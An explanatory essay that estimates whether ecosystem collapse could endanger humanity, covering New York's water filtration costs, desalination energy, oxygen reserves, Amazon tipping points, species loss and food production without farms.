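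The highest figure comes from a city council hearing. citymeetings.nyc's *Potential cost and logistics of building a filtration plant* (2024) is a transcript in which Rohit Aggarwala, then the head of the department, put the cost at $20 billion to perhaps $40 billion. He scaled up from a plant in Portland, Oregon, that would filter 135 million gallons a day for $2 billion. New York would need about 2 billion gallons a day to cover its busiest hour, so

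(2,000 ÷ 135) × $2 billion ≈ $30 billion

The City of Portland now expects its project to cost $2.56 billion, which would raise New York's figure to $38 billion. This estimate is rough because a bigger plant usually costs less per gallon and building in New York usually costs more. Aggarwala also said the city might manage with less capacity if it could smooth out the morning peak. The department had still not finished its own cost estimates in April 2026.

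Protection has so far cost about $100 million a year on average, less than most estimates of what the city would pay just to run a filtration plant.

#### Does the forest clean the water?

It is less clear that the forest cleans the water. In *On the value of natural ecosystems*, Sagoff (2016) questioned whether the Catskills are an example of nature purifying a city's water. He argued in an interview with Kenny that rain is already close to distilled water, so the land is more likely to add impurities than to remove them. Deer and beavers leave droppings in the woods, and the reservoirs met the standards before the city started its programme. William Harding, a biologist who ran a state forum on the watershed, replied that rain carries acid, mercury and other pollution. He cited studies that found germs could travel no more than 150 feet through soil, and pointed out that septic systems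 would not work if soil didn't purify water.

Harding is right about water that soaks through soil, but water that runs over the surface misses most of that filtering. Many of the city's projects also support Sagoff's point, since sewage works and septic tanks don't need trees to keep human waste out of streams. I would guess from this record that the forest mainly holds the soil in place and occupies land that would otherwise have houses and cattle on it.

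Land can supply clean water even if it is not untouched forest. The National Academies note that people used the Catskills intensively for generations, and that the recovered land now yields very clean water.

Living things also make the water worse. Birds fouled one key reservoir so badly that the city could not meet the limits on gut bacteria without a programme to control the birds, according to NYC DEP. Chlorine reacts with organic matter from soils, forests and wetlands to form by-products that may be harmful over many years. One group of by-products exceeded its legal limit in late 2021 and early 2022, after rain fell on snow and washed organic matter into the reservoirs. The department considers these by-products the biggest near-term threat to the filtration waiver, and thinks it "more and more likely" that the city will eventually have to filter its water. The 11 outside experts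 it convened still favour leaving the water unfiltered, according to NYC DEP's *Leading Scientists say New York City On Track* (2026).

#### If the forest died

If the trees in the Catskills died, rain would wash mud and rotting wood into the reservoirs. Cloudy water is harder to disinfect because particles shield germs from ultraviolet light. New York City would need filters, and probably better ones than it would need for today's water.

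A plant would cost $20 billion to $40 billion, or $2,100 to $4,200 for each person it served, which is expensive but within a rich city's means. By the tests set out earlier, the forest is not an essential input to New York's drinking water, because a replacement exists that does not depend on the forest.

Time could be a bigger problem than money. When full, the reservoirs hold about 580 billion gallons, enough for roughly 19 months at a billion gallons a day, but mud could spoil the water long before it ran out. New York did not seek a filtration waiver for its smaller Croton system in 1993, because it doubted the water would qualify, yet that system had no filtration plant until 2015. An emergency would presumably speed up construction, and in the meantime people could boil their water or add bleach.

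Poorer places would have a harder time getting clean water. About two billion people already lack a reliable supply of safe drinking water at home, although the technology to provide it is old and fairly cheap. Losing forests and wetlands would make their water dirtier, and many would fall ill because they lack pipes, pumps and chlorine.

### Water to drink and water to grow food

An adult drinks roughly 3 litres of water a day. Growing that person's food takes about 3,000 litres a day, though this varies widely with diet and climate. Crops use so much because water vapour escapes through the pores their leaves open to take in carbon dioxide. Most of this water is rain that falls directly on fields and pasture, so nobody pumps it or pays for it.

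Modern desalination plants force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt, using about 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic metre (1,000 litres) of fresh water. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum of about 1 kWh per cubic metre for a plant that turns half its seawater into fresh water, so better engineering could not cut energy use by much more than two-thirds.

The table applies the 3.5 kWh figure to eight billion people and compares the result with world electricity generation of about 30,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) a year.

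| Use of water | Litres per person per day | kWh per person per day | TWh per year for everyone | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 3 | 0.01 | 31 | 0.1% |
| Drinking, cooking and basic washing | 50 | 0.18 | 510 | 1.7% |
| Growing food | 3,000 | 10.5 | 31,000 | About 100% |

Desalinating one person's drinking water for a day takes about as much electricity as a 10-watt bulb uses in an hour. Desalinating New York's whole supply, at 400 litres per person per day, would need about 550 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. But desalinating the water used to grow everyone's food would take all the electricity the world generates.

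That last figure is an extreme case, because rain would not stop. Farmers take around 2,700 cubic kilometres of water a year from rivers and aquifers for irrigation. Replacing only that water with desalinated water would take about 9,500 TWh a year, nearly a third of the world's electricity. Pumping it inland would add to this, since lifting a cubic metre of water by 1,000 metres takes at least 2.7 kWh, almost as much as desalinating it.

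Households could afford desalinated water, but wheat farmers generally could not. New Yorkers pay less than two cents a gallon for water, or at most about $5 per cubic metre (Garcia, 2026, *Testimony of Lisa Garcia Commissioner New York City Department of Environmental Protection*). Large new desalination plants can produce water for $0.50 to $1 per cubic metre, excluding delivery. A kilogram of wheat takes about 1,500 litres to grow, so even at $0.50 per cubic metre, the water alone would cost $0.75, about three times what the wheat usually sells for.

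*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that the world will not run out of fresh water, since rain renews it every year and people could recycle and desalinate far more. This is convincing for drinking water but much less so for staple crops in dry regions, where farmers would need to switch crops, move or find a way to grow food with less water. Greenhouses and microbial tanks lose much less water to the air than open fields, so the 3,000-litre figure would not apply to them.

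Changes in sea life can disrupt desalination too. In 2008 and 2009 an algal bloom in the Persian Gulf clogged several desalination plants and forced them to shut, some for weeks. A mass death of plankton might cause similar trouble while the remains rotted. But operators can add filters, and manufacturers make the plastic membranes from oil and gas.

### How long the oxygen would last

The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, which is 23% of its weight of about 5.1 million billion tonnes.

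Plants and plankton add to this stock when they use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugars. After subtracting what they use themselves, they store about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Each 12 tonnes of carbon they store releases 32 tonnes of oxygen, so

yearly oxygen production = 105 × (32 ÷ 12) ≈ 280 billion tonnes

stock ÷ yearly production = 1,200,000 ÷ 280 ≈ 4,300 years

Animals, fungi and microbes consume about 280 billion tonnes of oxygen a year. The amount in the air stays nearly constant because they live on what plants and plankton make, and photosynthesis releases about as much oxygen as they use. If photosynthesis stopped, they would soon run out of food, and they would stop using oxygen once they had died and finished rotting. The oxygen in the air would therefore last longer than the roughly 4,300 years it would take to use it up at today's rate.

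The better calculation asks how much dead matter there is to rot. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Soils contain another 1,500 to 2,400 billion tonnes, depending on how deep one counts. Taking the higher figure, and assuming that every bit of it decays,

oxygen used = (550 + 2,400) × (32 ÷ 12) ≈ 7,900 billion tonnes

which is 0.7% of the stock. Adding the carbon in permanently frozen ground and the organic matter dissolved in the sea brings the total to a little over 1%. The effect on breathing would be like climbing a hill about 100 metres high. The carbon dioxide from all this decay would be a much more serious problem.

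Once the decay had finished, oxygen would be lost mainly to iron, sulphur and ancient carbon in rocks, which slowly combine with it when erosion exposes them. Volcanic gases would take up a little more. Together, these processes use very roughly half a billion tonnes of oxygen a year. At that rate, the whole stock would last over two million years. Oxygen would take about 800,000 years to fall by a third. Air at sea level would then hold about as much oxygen per breath as it does today in La Paz, Bolivia, where hundreds of thousands of people live.

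This supports the forum post's estimate of hundreds of thousands of years, which the post gives without a calculation. All species of marine phytoplankton (tiny drifting organisms that photosynthesise) together produce about half of the world's oxygen, though the post mentions a popular fear that a single species produces that much. People would still have plenty of oxygen to breathe if all phytoplankton were lost.

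### If machines removed the oxygen

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which automated companies keep producing while the resources that people need "gradually become depleted or destroyed". To deplete oxygen, the companies would have to take it out of the air, because killing the plants would not deplete it on any timescale that matters to people.

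Ordinary industry could not remove enough oxygen from the air to make it unbreathable. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, a common estimate of all that might ever be extracted, would use less than 2% of the oxygen. Making metal would also remove little. Iron ore already contains oxygen, which smelting strips out, so iron that later rusts only regains the oxygen removed from the ore.

Removing oxygen deliberately would be possible in principle. Industrial plants already separate it from air, using about 0.2 kWh per kilogram at best. To remove half of it, they would need

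600,000 billion tonnes × 200 kWh per tonne = 120 million TWh

or about 4,000 years of the world's electricity. They would also have to keep the oxygen from escaping. As a liquid, it would fill Lake Superior more than 40 times.

An industrial base with a thousand times today's electricity could supply the energy in four years. Unless that power came from sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, its waste heat would warm the planet more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would. People might well die of the heat before they ran short of oxygen. So a vastly larger machine economy could conceivably kill people by depleting oxygen, but this is a poor example of what happens when ecosystems collapse.

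Arable land is the strongest of Critch's three examples, because people depend on it for most of their food and a harvest can fail in a single season. Drinking water could run short within days if the pumps stopped or someone cut off the power, but a society with working machines could make enough of it even on a planet with no forests. Water for crops could run short even if the machines kept working.

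## How far ecosystems could collapse

Ecological damage has not yet made the world's staple crops fail. Grain harvests are near record highs, although wildlife has declined for decades. Whether harvests can hold up depends on how much further the damage could go, which well-informed people disagree about.

### The UK government's worst case

In its national security assessment of January 2026, the UK government judged that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse if biodiversity loss continues at its current rate. Officials reviewed the scientific literature and consulted 81 experts, but they say the assessment is not a scientific report. It describes a reasonable worst case, a bad outcome that planners should prepare for even though it may not be the most likely one.

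The experts voted on which features would make an ecosystem's collapse most damaging to Britain. Scale of impact came top with 70 votes. Officials then chose six regions that had at least three of the top five features. A collapse in these regions would matter most to Britain, but they are not necessarily the closest to collapse.

The table shows when the government sees a "realistic possibility" of collapse starting, which means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%. The reefs and mangroves of South East Asia count as one region.

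| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time to change state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal (northern) forests, Russia | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Boreal forests, Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
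| Congo rainforest | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

Most of these changes would be slow. If the Amazon began to collapse in 2050, the collapse would finish between 2100 and 2150. But reefs could collapse within a decade. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84% of the world's reef area got hot enough for bleaching, in which corals expel the algae that feed them, according to Common Dreams' *‘The Diagnosis Is Unambiguous’* (2026).

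The government has high confidence that ecosystems are degrading but low confidence in exactly when any collapse would happen, so the dates are reasonable for planning but weak as forecasts. The true thresholds may be higher or lower than scientists think, and some ecosystems may already have passed theirs. It is unclear whether the 40% to 50% is the chance of a collapse starting in the world as it is, or only under worst-case assumptions.

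No single collapse in the table would stop most of the world's crops from growing. The more realistic danger is that several farming regions do badly at once. The government thinks food prices would almost certainly rise significantly if production collapsed in two or more breadbaskets, the regions that grow much of the world's grain.

### What crossing a planetary boundary means

In 2009 a group of scientists proposed nine planetary boundaries, or limits on human pressure on the processes that keep the Earth stable. The UK assessment found that six had been crossed as of 2023. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) puts the number at seven.

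According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four of the seven crossed boundaries are in a high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the biosphere, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and aerosols (fine particles in the air) remain within their limits.

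The planetary boundaries are meant to keep the Earth close to the conditions of roughly the last 12,000 years, when people developed farming. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious damage, but it does not mean that the Earth has passed a tipping point, beyond which a change reinforces itself and is often irreversible.

The boundaries in the institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) differ greatly. Factories and nitrogen-fixing crops add about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year to farmland, against a boundary of 62 million. This nitrogen causes serious pollution, but much of it is the fertiliser that keeps harvests high. For novel entities, the boundary is zero untested chemicals, so a single one would breach it.

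The boundary for ocean acidification is based on an index of how easily corals and shellfish can build their shells. The index stood at 2.84 in 2025, just below the minimum of 2.86. The institute raised that minimum in the same report after revising its estimate of the ocean's original state, so the crossing does not mark a sudden change in the sea.

Extinction is further beyond its limit. The boundary is 10 extinctions a year for every million species, and the actual rate is somewhere between 100 and 1,000. At a constant rate *r*, the time to lose half of all species is

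ln 2 ÷ r

which is about 6,900 years at the lower rate and 690 years at the higher one. That is extremely fast by geological standards but slow compared with a failed harvest. The rate could also rise as habitats shrink and the climate warms.

### Which pressures could end a civilisation

Kareiva and Carranza, in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), asked which of the boundaries could end civilisation as we know it, in one region or worldwide. They set aside ozone depletion, which an international treaty is reversing, and counted nitrogen and phosphorus separately. Of the remaining nine pressures, they thought climate change, disruption of fresh water and ocean acidification could pose an existential risk. They judged the other six unlikely to do so: nitrogen, phosphorus, biodiversity loss, land use, aerosols and chemical pollution.

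Their view of biodiversity is the most surprising, given that both are environmental scientists. They thought the world could plausibly lose half its species, but they could not see how that would bring down a civilisation. Despite extinctions, the number of species in any one place often stays about the same, because newcomers replace the ones that disappear. They accepted that losing 90% of species might be apocalyptic, but they knew of nobody who predicted it.

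They also argued that people usually respond to damage they can see. The London fog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, and Britain soon brought in pollution controls. Carbon dioxide does most of its harm after a long delay, and warming causes soils and burning forests to release more of it, so society may respond too late.

Kareiva and Carranza also worried about stresses that occur at the same time. During a heatwave in India in 2012, farmers needed more power for irrigation while households turned up their air conditioning. The grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost electricity.

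This explains well why a disaster might take people by surprise. It is much weaker evidence that the disaster would be existential, since the blackout and the other modern examples were regional and people recovered. If interactions between stresses are the main danger, it also makes little sense to rule out land use as a cause by considering it alone, since land use and climate change act together in the Amazon.

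### How the Amazon could tip

The Amazon rainforest helps to make its own rain, so losing part of the forest can dry out the rest:

1. Winds bring moist air from the Atlantic, and rain falls on the eastern forest.
2. Trees take up much of this water and release it through their leaves as vapour. The wind carries the vapour west, where it falls as rain again. By common estimates, a quarter to a half of the basin's rain is recycled like this.
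3. Where people clear the forest, more rain runs off into rivers and less returns to the air. Forest further west then gets less rain.
4. Some trees die of drought, and fire spreads into forest that used to be too wet to burn. Grass grows in the gaps and burns easily, so another fire may come before young trees are big enough to survive it.
5. With fewer trees, even less water returns to the air, and the forest further west dries out more.

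Suppose that each hectare of lost forest causes the loss of another *g* hectares through this loop. Those losses cause *g*² more, and so on, so the total loss for each hectare cleared is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

If *g* is 0.3, clearing 100 hectares eventually leads to a total loss of about 143 hectares. If *g* is 0.8, the total is 500. Once *g* reaches 1, the tipping point, the loss continues until no vulnerable forest is left. Hotter air dries out trees, so global warming raises *g* even if nobody clears another hectare. The real value of *g* varies across the basin, and some parts could turn into savannah while others remained forest.

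The UK government thinks the Amazon is likely to collapse once people have cleared 20% to 25% of it, if temperatures also rise and fires spread. People have cleared 17% so far. The original forest covered about 6 million square kilometres, so clearing 10,000 square kilometres a year would bring the total to 20% in 18 years and 25% in 48. These timings are only an illustration, because the threshold is uncertain and the rate of clearing depends heavily on policy.

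### Do collapses spread?

A cascade occurs when the collapse of one ecosystem pushes another past its threshold. If the whole Amazon died back, the carbon it released would warm the world by perhaps 0.2°C. That would make things somewhat worse for reefs and northern forests, but it is small compared with the roughly 1.4°C of warming people have already caused. The dieback would do more damage by reducing rainfall on farms south of the forest, in one of the world's main soya-growing regions.

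In *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, Tandena Wagner of the EcoResilience Initiative, a biodiversity conservation group, argues that cascades rarely happen. Wagner looked for the worst documented cases and found six. In one, starfish died off, and the sea urchins they ate multiplied and stripped kelp forests bare. In another, the loss of the moa, a giant flightless bird, and the arrival of foreign mammals led to the extinction of half of New Zealand's plant-eating birds. The drying of the Amazon is also among the six.

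Wagner found no collapse of a neighbouring ecosystem in any of the six cases. Land destroyed by volcanic eruptions or by Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, tended to recover in 40 to 80 years.

This is decent evidence that local collapses stay local, though it comes from one person's search. It is weaker evidence against a global collapse, because devastated land recovers partly through seeds and animals arriving from healthy land nearby, and through continued rain. Ecosystems can also fail together without any cascade. The UK government thinks simultaneous collapses are likely because the same pressures affect many ecosystems. Wagner accepts that weakened ecosystems are probably more prone to cascades, and that climate change is more likely to cause cascades than the loss of a few species is.

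#### Rich countries with little nature

Wagner also points to the Netherlands, which has one of the highest incomes in Europe but scores only 28% on an index of how much of a country's original wildlife remains. The Dutch example shows that farmers can grow a lot of food in a landscape with little wild nature.

However, Dutch farmers import animal feed, and the Rhine brings them water from as far away as the Alps. An article in the Irish Examiner similarly argues that Ireland can get by with depleted ecosystems because tropical forests, ocean currents and other large natural systems elsewhere have a stabilising effect. If these systems also failed, no country could rely on healthier ecosystems abroad.

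#### Cascades through trade

Damage can also spread through markets, even when no second ecosystem collapses. In 2010, heat, drought and wildfires destroyed 17% of the wheat harvest in western Russia. Russia banned wheat exports, and prices rose sharply around the world. The UK government links the price rise to greater use of food banks in Britain and to unrest in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique.

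### How many species do people need?

Wagner estimates that 5,000 to 100,000 species, at most about 1% of the total, would be more than enough for bare human survival. The method was to guess how many species each ecosystem service needs, usually between 1 and 20, add these up, and multiply by the number of biomes (broad types of habitat). There are 85 biomes on a coarse count and about 500 on a finer one. The totals in the post imply

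85 × 88 = 7,480 species

500 × 163 = 81,500 species

which Wagner rounded outwards. The post gives the lower end as 0.01% of all species, but this must be a slip. The totals imply about 8.7 million species in all, of which 5,000 would be 0.06%.

Wagner acknowledges several flaws in the estimate. The list omits some services and the processes that support the listed ones, which lowers the estimate. But the method also counts a species twice if it lives in two biomes and assumes that even salt lakes need a full set of services, and both of these raise it.

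In replies to comments on an earlier post, *Present day benefits of nature to humanity*, Wagner said that the calculation assumed "perfect knowledge and handpicked extinctions" and left out natural disasters and tipping points. Wagner said the true number might be ten times higher. Wagner considered 1% to 10% of species probable but was more comfortable assuming 20% to 30%, and wrote, "I'm not confident about any of this."

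The assumption of handpicked extinctions matters a great deal. Suppose that any one of 20 species could do a job alone, and that each has the same independent chance *q* of going extinct. The chance of losing all 20 is *q*²⁰:

| Share of species lost | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Spare species therefore protect an ecosystem very well against losing half of its species, but poorly against losing 99%. Real extinctions are also not independent, which weakens this protection. One commenter compared species to shares in a portfolio, because having many helps only if they respond differently to the same shock. A drought might kill one kind of tree and spare another, or it might kill both.

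Wagner replied with the rule of thumb that keeping half the species preserves 75% of an ecosystem's stability and keeping a quarter preserves 50%. If each further halving removes another 25 points, no stability remains at one-sixteenth of the species, or about 6%. The rule is too rough to apply to the whole world, but it doesn't support a minimum of 1%.

Extinctions need not be random. If only a few species were keeping people alive, people would presumably try hard to protect them, as Wagner argues. People could store seeds, breed animals and control pests. That is a good reason to doubt that extinctions alone would wipe out humanity.

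Wheat, rice and maize supply over 40% of the calories people eat, so billions could starve if these three crops failed, even with plenty of seed in storage. Wagner considers the estimate higher than "a handful of humans" would need, but very low for maintaining ecosystem services worldwide.

### What a near-total collapse looked like

The worst known mass extinction took place about 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period. Huge volcanic eruptions in what is now Siberia released carbon dioxide over many thousands of years. Tropical seas warmed by roughly 10°C, and by most estimates, 80% to 95% of marine species died out.

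On land, forests disappeared from large areas, including the swamps of the southern continents. In parts of South Africa, winding rivers gave way to many shallow, shifting channels, probably because fewer roots held the banks together. Coal forms from thick layers of dead swamp plants, and geologists have found almost none from the next ten million years or so. Large swamp forests seem to have taken about that long to return.

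Smaller plants covered much of the bare ground far sooner, and some animals survived throughout, including the ancestors of mammals. Some researchers who study fossil plants doubt that plants suffered a mass extinction, since many groups that vanished from one region survived in another. Even the worst collapse on record may therefore have been patchy on land. A patchy collapse could still ruin farmers, who need a harvest every year.

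The extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago was much quicker. After an asteroid struck, dust and soot probably blocked enough sunlight to stop most photosynthesis for months, and possibly for up to two years. Forests died in many places, and ferns were often the first plants to spread afterwards. Many other plants grew back from seeds and roots. Most plants can apparently die without most plant species going extinct, so a count of surviving species would badly understate the risk of starvation before plants recovered.

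### What present trends could cause

Present trends could plausibly cause a partial collapse this century, at least in many regions. Reefs are the clearest case. Losing most wild pollinators and fisheries worldwide would require much more decline, and that loss is avoidable. Kareiva and Carranza note that catch limits have restored fish stocks where governments enforced them properly.

Present trends alone would probably not cause an agricultural collapse. Farmers can respond to gradual change by switching crops or moving, and it would take extraordinary bad luck for most of the world's farmland to fail for several years in a row. Extreme warming is the main reason for doubt, especially if climate feedbacks are stronger than expected. A sudden loss of sunlight, caused by soot from a large nuclear war or by an enormous volcanic eruption, could cause a collapse more directly.

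A near-total collapse would need a separate cause, such as an asteroid. Wagner agrees that only bigger catastrophes could cause one, with ecological damage at most the final contributing factor. Scientists have also warned that mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical, could gravely harm people, animals and plants if anyone created them.

The cause of the collapse would also affect how much industry survived. A nuclear war would destroy power stations and factories along with harvests. A volcanic winter could ruin harvests worldwide but leave most factories standing, which is closer to the situation Critch had in mind.

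## Feeding people without farms or fisheries

If harvests failed worldwide but factories kept running, people could make food from natural gas, electricity and wood. Chemists have known for decades how to do much of this. It is far less certain that anyone could build enough food factories before stored food ran out.

Most of the research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to prevent famine after a global catastrophe. In *Food Without Agriculture*, García Martínez, Behr and Denkenberger found that industry can make fat, carbohydrate, protein, all the amino acids and several vitamins without farms. Some of the processes waste far more energy than others.

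### Bacteria grown on natural gas

Some bacteria that live in swamps feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. To grow them as food, operators pump natural gas, oxygen and ammonia into a tank of water and minerals. The bacteria get energy and carbon from the methane, and each kilogram of methane yields about 0.8 kilograms of dry bacteria. The broth that leaves the tank is 1% to 3% bacteria, so machines spin them out, break them open and dry them. Manufacturers call the powder single-cell protein, though it also contains fat and carbohydrate.

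García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Methane Single Cell Protein* that making a kilogram of single-cell protein from methane takes 31 to 42.5 kWh of energy, mostly as gas. A kilogram contains about 6 kWh of food energy, so 15% to 20% of the energy used ends up in the food.

Bacteria are also rich in nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), which can cause gout and kidney stones. An adult would reach the safe daily limit after eating 234 kcal of untreated powder. Heating the bacteria briefly to 60–70°C makes their own enzymes break down the RNA, which then leaks out.

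Companies already make this powder, mostly for fish and livestock. A typical commercial plant makes 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, but Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries ran one that could make up to 75,000 tonnes a year from methanol, and some Soviet plants made around 100,000 tonnes from petroleum wax.

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asked whether the United States could feed itself if every plant died at once and foreign trade stopped. Richards found that gas-fed bacteria were the best option. Producing them would require about 16% of US gas production, 6% of US electricity and just over 700 factories, each making 100,000 tonnes a year and feeding about 460,000 people.

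The rest of the world has much less gas per person than the United States. García Martínez and colleagues estimated in 2022 that supplying everyone's protein would take 12.5% to 25% of the world's gas as feedstock, but supplying all their calories could take up to 97% if gas also heated the factories. Richards's figure is consistent with these estimates, since Americans are 4% of the world's people and produce about a quarter of its gas.

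*Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a later ALLFED review (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), claims that the world's gas could supply nearly three times the calories everyone needs. This looks like a mistake, because the figures in the 2022 paper it cites imply only one to one and a half times.

### Bacteria grown on hydrogen

Other bacteria get their energy from hydrogen and their carbon from carbon dioxide, so they can grow without any fossil stock. Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, describe a plant designed around the process of Solar Foods, a Finnish company that employs two of the authors:

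1. Electrolysers use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.
2. Other machines capture carbon dioxide from the air and make ammonia.
3. Bacteria grow on these ingredients in 120 tanks of 200 cubic metres each, at 30°C.
4. Steam pasteurises the broth, and separators and dryers turn it into a powder that is about 65% protein.

The bacteria can survive hours without fresh hydrogen or carbon dioxide, which makes it easier to run the plant on solar and wind power. According to *Protein without farms*, some strains can take nitrogen directly from the air, which would remove the need for ammonia.

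Turning electricity into food this way wastes most of the energy, though less than most alternatives do. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski et al., 2025) compared 12 processes that start from carbon dioxide. Hydrogen-fed bacteria and synthetic fats were the most efficient, with a little over 10% of the energy ending up in the food.

Solar Foods has a working demonstration plant. Under Fasihi and colleagues' plan, a plant would make about 16,000 tonnes of powder a year in 2028, and one ten times as big would follow in 2030. By 2050 the industry would make 30 million tonnes of protein a year, about 10% of the protein people are expected to eat. At that pace, the industry would be of little use in a famine that began this decade.

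### Sugar from wood and fat from coal

Wood is mostly sugars linked in long chains that people cannot digest. A factory can remove the lignin that binds the wood and break the chains into simple sugars. If it recovered half the wood's dry weight as sugar, about 40% of the wood's energy would end up in food.

Richards estimates that converted ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could make enough sugar in a year to provide 52% of Americans' calories. They would use about 40% of the wood the country already harvests. Converting a plant costs about a seventh as much as building capacity for gas-fed bacteria. Richards assumes production could start after six months.

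Sugar supplies only energy, however. If the rest of the diet were gas-fed bacteria, sugar could provide about a third of the calories before people ran short of fat. Mushrooms grown on the wood would be more nutritious but would take 15 to 25 times as much wood for the same calories.

Forests might keep supplying wood after an agricultural collapse, but after a near-total collapse of the biosphere, people would be using up a stock of dead trees. America's trees could supply all the country's calories for about 77 years if they did not rot, but rot would shorten that time.

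Fat is easier to make from simple chemicals than sugar is. Glucose has four carbon atoms that can each take either of two mirror-image arrangements, so a reaction that does not control them gets the right combination about once in 2⁴ = 16 attempts. Most fats do not have this problem. During the Second World War, German chemists made a synthetic fat called "coal butter", and some soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kcal of it a day.

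Richards calculates that modern methods could turn 7% of US gas into enough fat to provide all of the country's calories. That is less than half of the gas that bacteria would need, and implies that roughly 40% of its energy ends up in the fat. But the process also needs glycerol, which US manufacturers get by making biodiesel from crops. They could make glycerol from oil instead, but that would take about twice as much chlorine as the country now produces. No one makes synthetic fat on a large scale today, and people could not live on it alone because it contains no protein.

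### Why lamps won't replace fields

Growing ordinary crops indoors would solve most of the nutritional problems, but lamps turn only part of their electricity into light, and plants turn only a small part of that light into food. At that efficiency, about 1%, feeding the United States would take almost seven times the country's electricity, before counting cooling and other losses. Commercial indoor farms mainly grow lettuce and herbs, which people don't buy for the calories.

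High-tech greenhouses use sunlight, but filtering and controlling their air would still take about 125% of US electricity. Simple greenhouses need far less electricity and might work well against cold, but they would not protect crops from airborne disease.

The table compares the routes. Efficiency means the share of the energy put in that ends up in food.

| Route | Main inputs | Efficiency | What the food lacks | Output today | Time to build |
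|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-fed bacteria | Natural gas, oxygen, ammonia, electricity | 15–20% | Some vitamins and essential fats | Small, mostly animal feed | 6 months to 4 years |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria | Electricity, water, carbon dioxide, ammonia | Just over 10% | Probably much the same | A demonstration plant | Large plants planned for 2028 and 2030 |
| Wood sugar | Wood, heat | Roughly 40% | Everything except energy | Very little as food | About 6 months for converted plants |
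| Synthetic fat | Gas, coal or oil, plus glycerol | Roughly 40% from gas, just over 10% from carbon dioxide | Protein and most vitamins | None on a large scale | Uncertain, since several chemical industries would have to grow |
| Crops under lamps | Electricity, seeds, fertiliser | About 1% | Little, with enough kinds of crop | Mainly salad and herbs | Limited by the power supply |

### How much electricity people would need

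An adult who eats 2,100 kcal a day takes in 2.44 kWh of food energy. For eight billion people, that comes to

2.44 kWh × 365 × 8 billion ≈ 7,100 TWh a year

With the 10% efficiency of the best electrical routes, the electricity needed is

7,100 ÷ 0.10 = 71,000 TWh a year

which is about 2.4 times the 30,000 TWh or so that the world generates. Even if every power station did nothing else, it could feed only about 3.4 billion people. The plants would have to reach an efficiency of 24% for today's electricity to feed everyone, and would leave no power for anything else.

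Ten million people would need 8.9 TWh of food energy a year. Making that food with electricity at 10% efficiency would take 89 TWh, or 0.3% of what the world generates. About ten large nuclear reactors could supply it.

| Route | Electricity for 8 billion people | Share of world electricity | Electricity for 10 million people | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria or synthetic fat from carbon dioxide | 71,000 TWh | 240% | 89 TWh | 0.3% |
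| Crops under lamps | 710,000 TWh | 2,400% | 890 TWh | 3% |
| Gas-fed bacteria | About 5,700 TWh, plus nearly all the world's gas | 19% | 7 TWh, plus about 0.1% of the world's gas | 0.02% |

These figures exclude wasted food, which would add perhaps an eighth to them. They are also based on people getting all their calories from one source, which would be unhealthy but makes the routes easy to compare.

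Energy is a hard limit on feeding eight billion people by the electrical routes and close to a hard limit on feeding them by the gas routes. It barely limits feeding ten million people, for whom 16 to 22 large gas-fed plants would be enough, at a cost of roughly $8 billion to $17 billion.

### How long stored food would last

García Martínez and colleagues put the world's food stocks at about six months' supply in their 2025 review. The figure comes from a 2014 book, but it still looks about right. By common estimates, the world has 800 to 900 million tonnes of grain left in store at the end of a season. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,400 kcal, so for 850 million tonnes

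(850 billion kg × 3,400) ÷ (8 billion people × 2,100) ≈ 170 days

This assumes that people eat all the grain themselves. About half of it is in China, so most countries have a much smaller buffer.

The United States has unusually large food stocks because it grows so much maize and soya for animal feed and fuel. Richards estimates that with strict rationing its food would last 21 to 22 months if disaster struck in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months if it struck in December.

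#### The race to build plants

ALLFED's 2022 estimate of how quickly people could build plants is optimistic. The researchers estimated from a plant's cost and the construction times of past factories that it would take 87 weeks to build. They assumed that crews working day and night could cut this to 27 weeks. With four weeks to prepare, the first plants would open at half capacity after about seven months, a month after the world's stored food ran out.

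The researchers also capped spending at $489 billion a year, the amount that chemical, power, paper and similar industries already invest. Under this limit, bacteria could supply 2% of the world's calories and 7% to 11% of its protein by the end of the first year. Supplying all the protein would take 2.5 to 4.5 years.

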